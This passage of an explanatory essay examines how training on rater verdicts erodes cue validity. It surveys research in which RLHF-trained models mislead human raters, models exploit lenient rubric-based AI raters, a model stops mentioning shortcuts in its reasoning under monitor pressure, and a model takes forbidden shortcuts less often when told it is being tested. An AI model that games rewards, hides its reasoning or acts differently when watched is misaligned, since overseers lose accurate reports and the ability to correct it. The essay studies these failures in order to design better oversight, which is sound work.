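Of these steps, the fixed formula and the physicians' criteria have the most evidence. Routing by confidence and showing only quotations worked for single factual sentences, but researchers haven't shown that either works for medical criteria. Quotations also stopped helping once raters had practised. The .62 threshold comes from fact-checking, so the overseer would have to set a new one. The evidence for private information adjustments comes from forecasting experiments, not chatbot ratings.

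The least tested step is having people read the message before they see the reply. Shi and colleagues suggest collecting a human judgment before showing any AI advice, but they didn't try it. An overseer could first test the step by planting emergencies of many kinds in a few hundred ordinary messages and comparing what the people and the AI model flag. If the model catches everything the people catch, the overseer can drop the human readers and spend the money on more of the pharmacist's time.

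## What changes when the AI is trained on the verdicts

If the developer also trains the chatbot on the protocol's scores, the chatbot's later answers will differ from the ones used to test the protocol. Unlike the tumours in the older research, a model changes in response to raters' verdicts, and it can often produce more of the rewarded cues without improving the quality those cues used to indicate.

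### How a good cue stops working

Suppose a rater has a matching (G) of .90 and a consistency (R_s) of .95, and C is zero. If the cues predict accuracy with an R_e of .80, the rater's achievement is .90 × .80 × .95 = .68. If training lowers R_e to .40, achievement halves to .34, even though the rater applies the same weights as consistently as before.

A single cue can easily lose its value. Suppose a chatbot gets 60% of questions right, and cites a source in 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. An answer with a source is then right 80% of the time, and the correlation between citing a source and being right is .50, so raters reasonably reward sources. After training on their ratings, the chatbot still gets 60% right but cites a source in 95% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. An answer with a source is now right only 61% of the time, and the correlation is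 about .10.

Matching (G) stays high only if training weakens all the cues in roughly the same proportion. For example, suppose two unrelated cues correlate .64 and .48 with accuracy, so that R_e is .80, and a rater weights them perfectly. If training makes the stronger cue worthless, R_e falls to .48. G also falls, from 1 to .60, because the rater still uses the old weights. With an R_s of .95, achievement drops from .76 to .27. This is a realistic danger because a model gains most by faking the cues that raters weight most heavily.

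R_e can also fall for a harmless reason. If training makes nearly every answer correct, little variation is left for any cue to predict. An overseer therefore has to measure answer quality as well as the correlations.

### Wrong answers that convince people

In the best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

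The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and one that imitated the votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for those. Because they had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

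The raters were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
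| Raters' errors, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although correctness barely changed. The last row covers only items that the models got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain that result. A lack of effort can't explain it either, because the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

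Raters said the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. The trained model's faulty programs had more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt.

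When Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the reward, not training itself.

The question-answering results may exaggerate the problem. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while the model, Llama 2, normally processes about 4,000 at a time. If it often didn't have access to the relevant part, arguing better was the easiest way to earn more reward. The programming task doesn't have this limitation, but its reward was a stand-in for human judgment, and only ten people rated the results.

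*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern with a different measure, testing a model before and after RLHF on several benchmarks. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, training also increased all four kinds of misleading language the study measured: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means using true statements to give a false impression.

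### Exploiting rubrics and AI raters

Rubrics replace a vague overall impression with specific questions, which might leave less room for reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well rubrics prevent it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. An AI rater checked each answer against a rubric, and its verdicts supplied the reward. Some runs used a weak rater, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three still stronger models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but their verdicts were not used in training.

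Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria the model had newly received credit for. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three stronger models rejected it. With the weak rater, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger rater, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger models (14 and 32 billion parameters) exploited the weak rater about as much on medical questions.

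Before training, the weak rater seemed tolerable for medicine. It agreed with the majority of the stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria and gave undeserved credit on only 10.3%. A rater's accuracy on one model's ordinary answers can therefore be a poor guide to how it will do once another model has trained against it.

The raters wrongly gave credit in three ways, roughly equally often: they accepted part of what a criterion required, something the answer only implied, or a statement that was merely on the right general topic. For example, a painkiller rubric might require a reply to warn of bleeding and describe the signs. A lenient rater could give full credit for the warning alone, and training would then not reward the model for adding the signs. The weak rater made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in similar proportions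 for both.

A better rater reduces such misreadings, but it can't supply criteria that the rubric lacks. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strongest models compare a model's medical answers from before and after its training with the stronger rater. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

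About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain. A model could earn those points by adding facts, warnings and headings, and lost little if some were false or irrelevant. The trained model's answers became much longer and contained more incorrect claims. The judges in this comparison were also AI models, so their low ratings of the long answers are not equivalent to human ratings. But the increase in incorrect claims suggests that the result is not just a matter of taste.

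Other exploits have more to do with how a response is written. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and padding as typical ones. It introduces a testbed in which researchers plant a known bias in an AI rater and observe how the model being trained exploits it.

### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

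Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. A model might write that it will make a program return the expected test results without solving the problem. The reasoning has been a useful cue because nobody rewarded the model for making it look good.

Google accidentally changed that in one training run. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. The run was small, and Google did not use it for Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

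| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% → 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that the model was taking more shortcuts, although anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious terms would have seen a large improvement. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the mentioned ones fallen only from 89 to 80. The number of suspicious terms fell much further, presumably because the model wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned.

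In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier experiment, *CoT Monitoring*, where models under strong pressure on their written reasoning kept taking shortcuts but stopped revealing them. Google cites its own case as an example of why it avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

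Developers may be able to recover some of what they lose this way. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The method uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to evade one. It made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had been degraded by other training, which in one case was training against a monitor. Avoiding the damage is still safer than repairing it, since an overseer may not know how much of the cue's value has returned.

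### Formulas and people as targets

A formula's consistency helped it beat judges in the older studies, but it also makes the formula easy to exploit. If a fixed rubric gives a certain phrase undeserved points, it will do so every time, whereas a person might be fooled by the phrase once and notice it the next time.

Human inconsistency offers little protection, because training responds to average reward. If raters approve invented statistics more often than an honest "I don't know", the model will learn to invent statistics, even though raters catch some of them.

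Exploitation is therefore a weak argument for returning to overall human verdicts, and rubrics at least make it easier to trace. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by type because each was tied to a particular criterion. With a single overall preference, an overseer would see the score rise without knowing which feature raised it.

The choice of cues probably matters more than who combines them. Some cues are much easier to fake than to earn. A model can add a paragraph or a link with almost no effort, but to pass a large and varied set of tests it usually has to write a program that works. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly gives priority to criteria that a program can verify. For each remaining criterion, it shows the AI rater only the evidence needed, which leaves fewer irrelevant features to sway the rating. For the ibuprofen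 reply, "the linked page gives the same dose limit" would be a better criterion than "the reply links to a health-service page".

Using one set of raters for training and another for testing doesn't solve the problem if both have the same weaknesses. One of the reward models was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena's visitors, and the AI trained with it misled a separate group of paid readers.

### Checks that stay out of training

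An overseer can keep some criteria out of the reward and use them only for testing. If the model's score rises on the eight criteria used in training but not on the two reserved ones, the improvement may not be real. The reserved criteria need to differ in kind from the rest, because if all ten reward an answer for mentioning something, a longer answer will do better on the reserved ones too. Better choices are criteria about what an answer should avoid, along with an overall judgment made without the rubric.

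The overseer can also keep one rater's scores out of the reward and use them as a check. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger AI model from a different family grades the answers every 20 training steps, alongside the rater that supplies the reward. A growing gap between their scores is a warning sign, but the absence of a gap is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because AI models share many errors.

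Reserved checks become less useful if developers keep using them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a reserved score has a standard error of 2 points and a developer picks the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions. That version's score will be about 3 points too high on average, by chance. Repeated selection can also favor versions that exploit the reserved check, even though developers never train the model on it. Developers therefore need another set of checks for the final test.

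Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no rater. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were for the same model without the rubric. A shrinking difference suggests that the model has learned what the rubric requires. In the four main runs, this measure closely followed the verdicts of the three stronger models, with correlations of .91 to .97. With the weak rater, it stopped improving at about the point where real progress stopped, while the training reward kept rising. A developer could use the measure to decide when to stop training, but not to find out what had gone wrong or whether the rubric was any good.

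### Auditing against outcomes

Human audits are useful only if the auditors have better evidence than the original raters had. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few answers may be fooled in the same way as the raters. An audit should compare verdicts with outcomes where possible, for example by running a program's full tests or giving experts as much time as they need.

Checking whether raters and reward models agree can miss serious damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reports that people failed to notice 91% of cases in which researchers had secretly swapped their stated preference. In a separate experiment, corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the strength of the reward signal but hardly changed the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers. The Bradley–Terry formula may explain why. If 90% of raters prefer answer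 A, reversing a fifth of the labels still leaves A winning 74% of the time. The gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0, but the reward model still scores A higher.

A fairly small audit can detect changes as large as those in the experiment on misleading answers. With 100 answers known to be wrong from each version of the model, a rise in approval from 41% to 65% would be about three and a half times its standard error. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take thousands of answers.

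Auditors also need to examine ordinary use, because some models behave differently when they have reason to think someone is testing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment that added one line to a task, saying the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% without the line and 53% with it). This was a single artificial task, but it shows how an audit could make a model look better than it is.

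### New cues and mistaken beliefs

When an audit shows that a cue has stopped working, people have to revise the list. They might replace "cites a source" with "the source supports the claim", or add a penalty for irrelevant warnings. They should then measure R_e again on answers from the newly trained model. They will have to repeat this process because the model can learn to exploit each new criterion in the next round of training.

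Another approach keeps the verdicts but tries to correct for the raters' mistaken beliefs. Suppose a rater gives 10 points to a program that works and none to one that doesn't. After seeing a program pass two simple tests, the rater thinks it has a 90% chance of working and gives it 9. If only 30% of programs that pass those tests work, the score should be 3. An overseer who understands how the rater formed the belief can correct the estimate while still valuing a working program as the rater does.

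Verdicts alone may not separate a rater's values from their beliefs. A rater who cares about working programs but trusts two tests too much could give the same scores as one who cares only about passing those tests. To tell them apart, the overseer needs a model of what raters believe when they see an output. A precise model may be unnecessary if the overseer can specify a range of possible beliefs that includes the right one. Researchers have proposed adapting large AI models so that their internal states represent what a human evaluator would believe.

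So far this is mostly theory. A practical first step would be to ask raters what they checked and how likely they think the output is to be correct, then compare their answers with outcomes. In the programming experiment, this would have shown that people trusted their own simple tests too much, and the developer could have given them harder tests.
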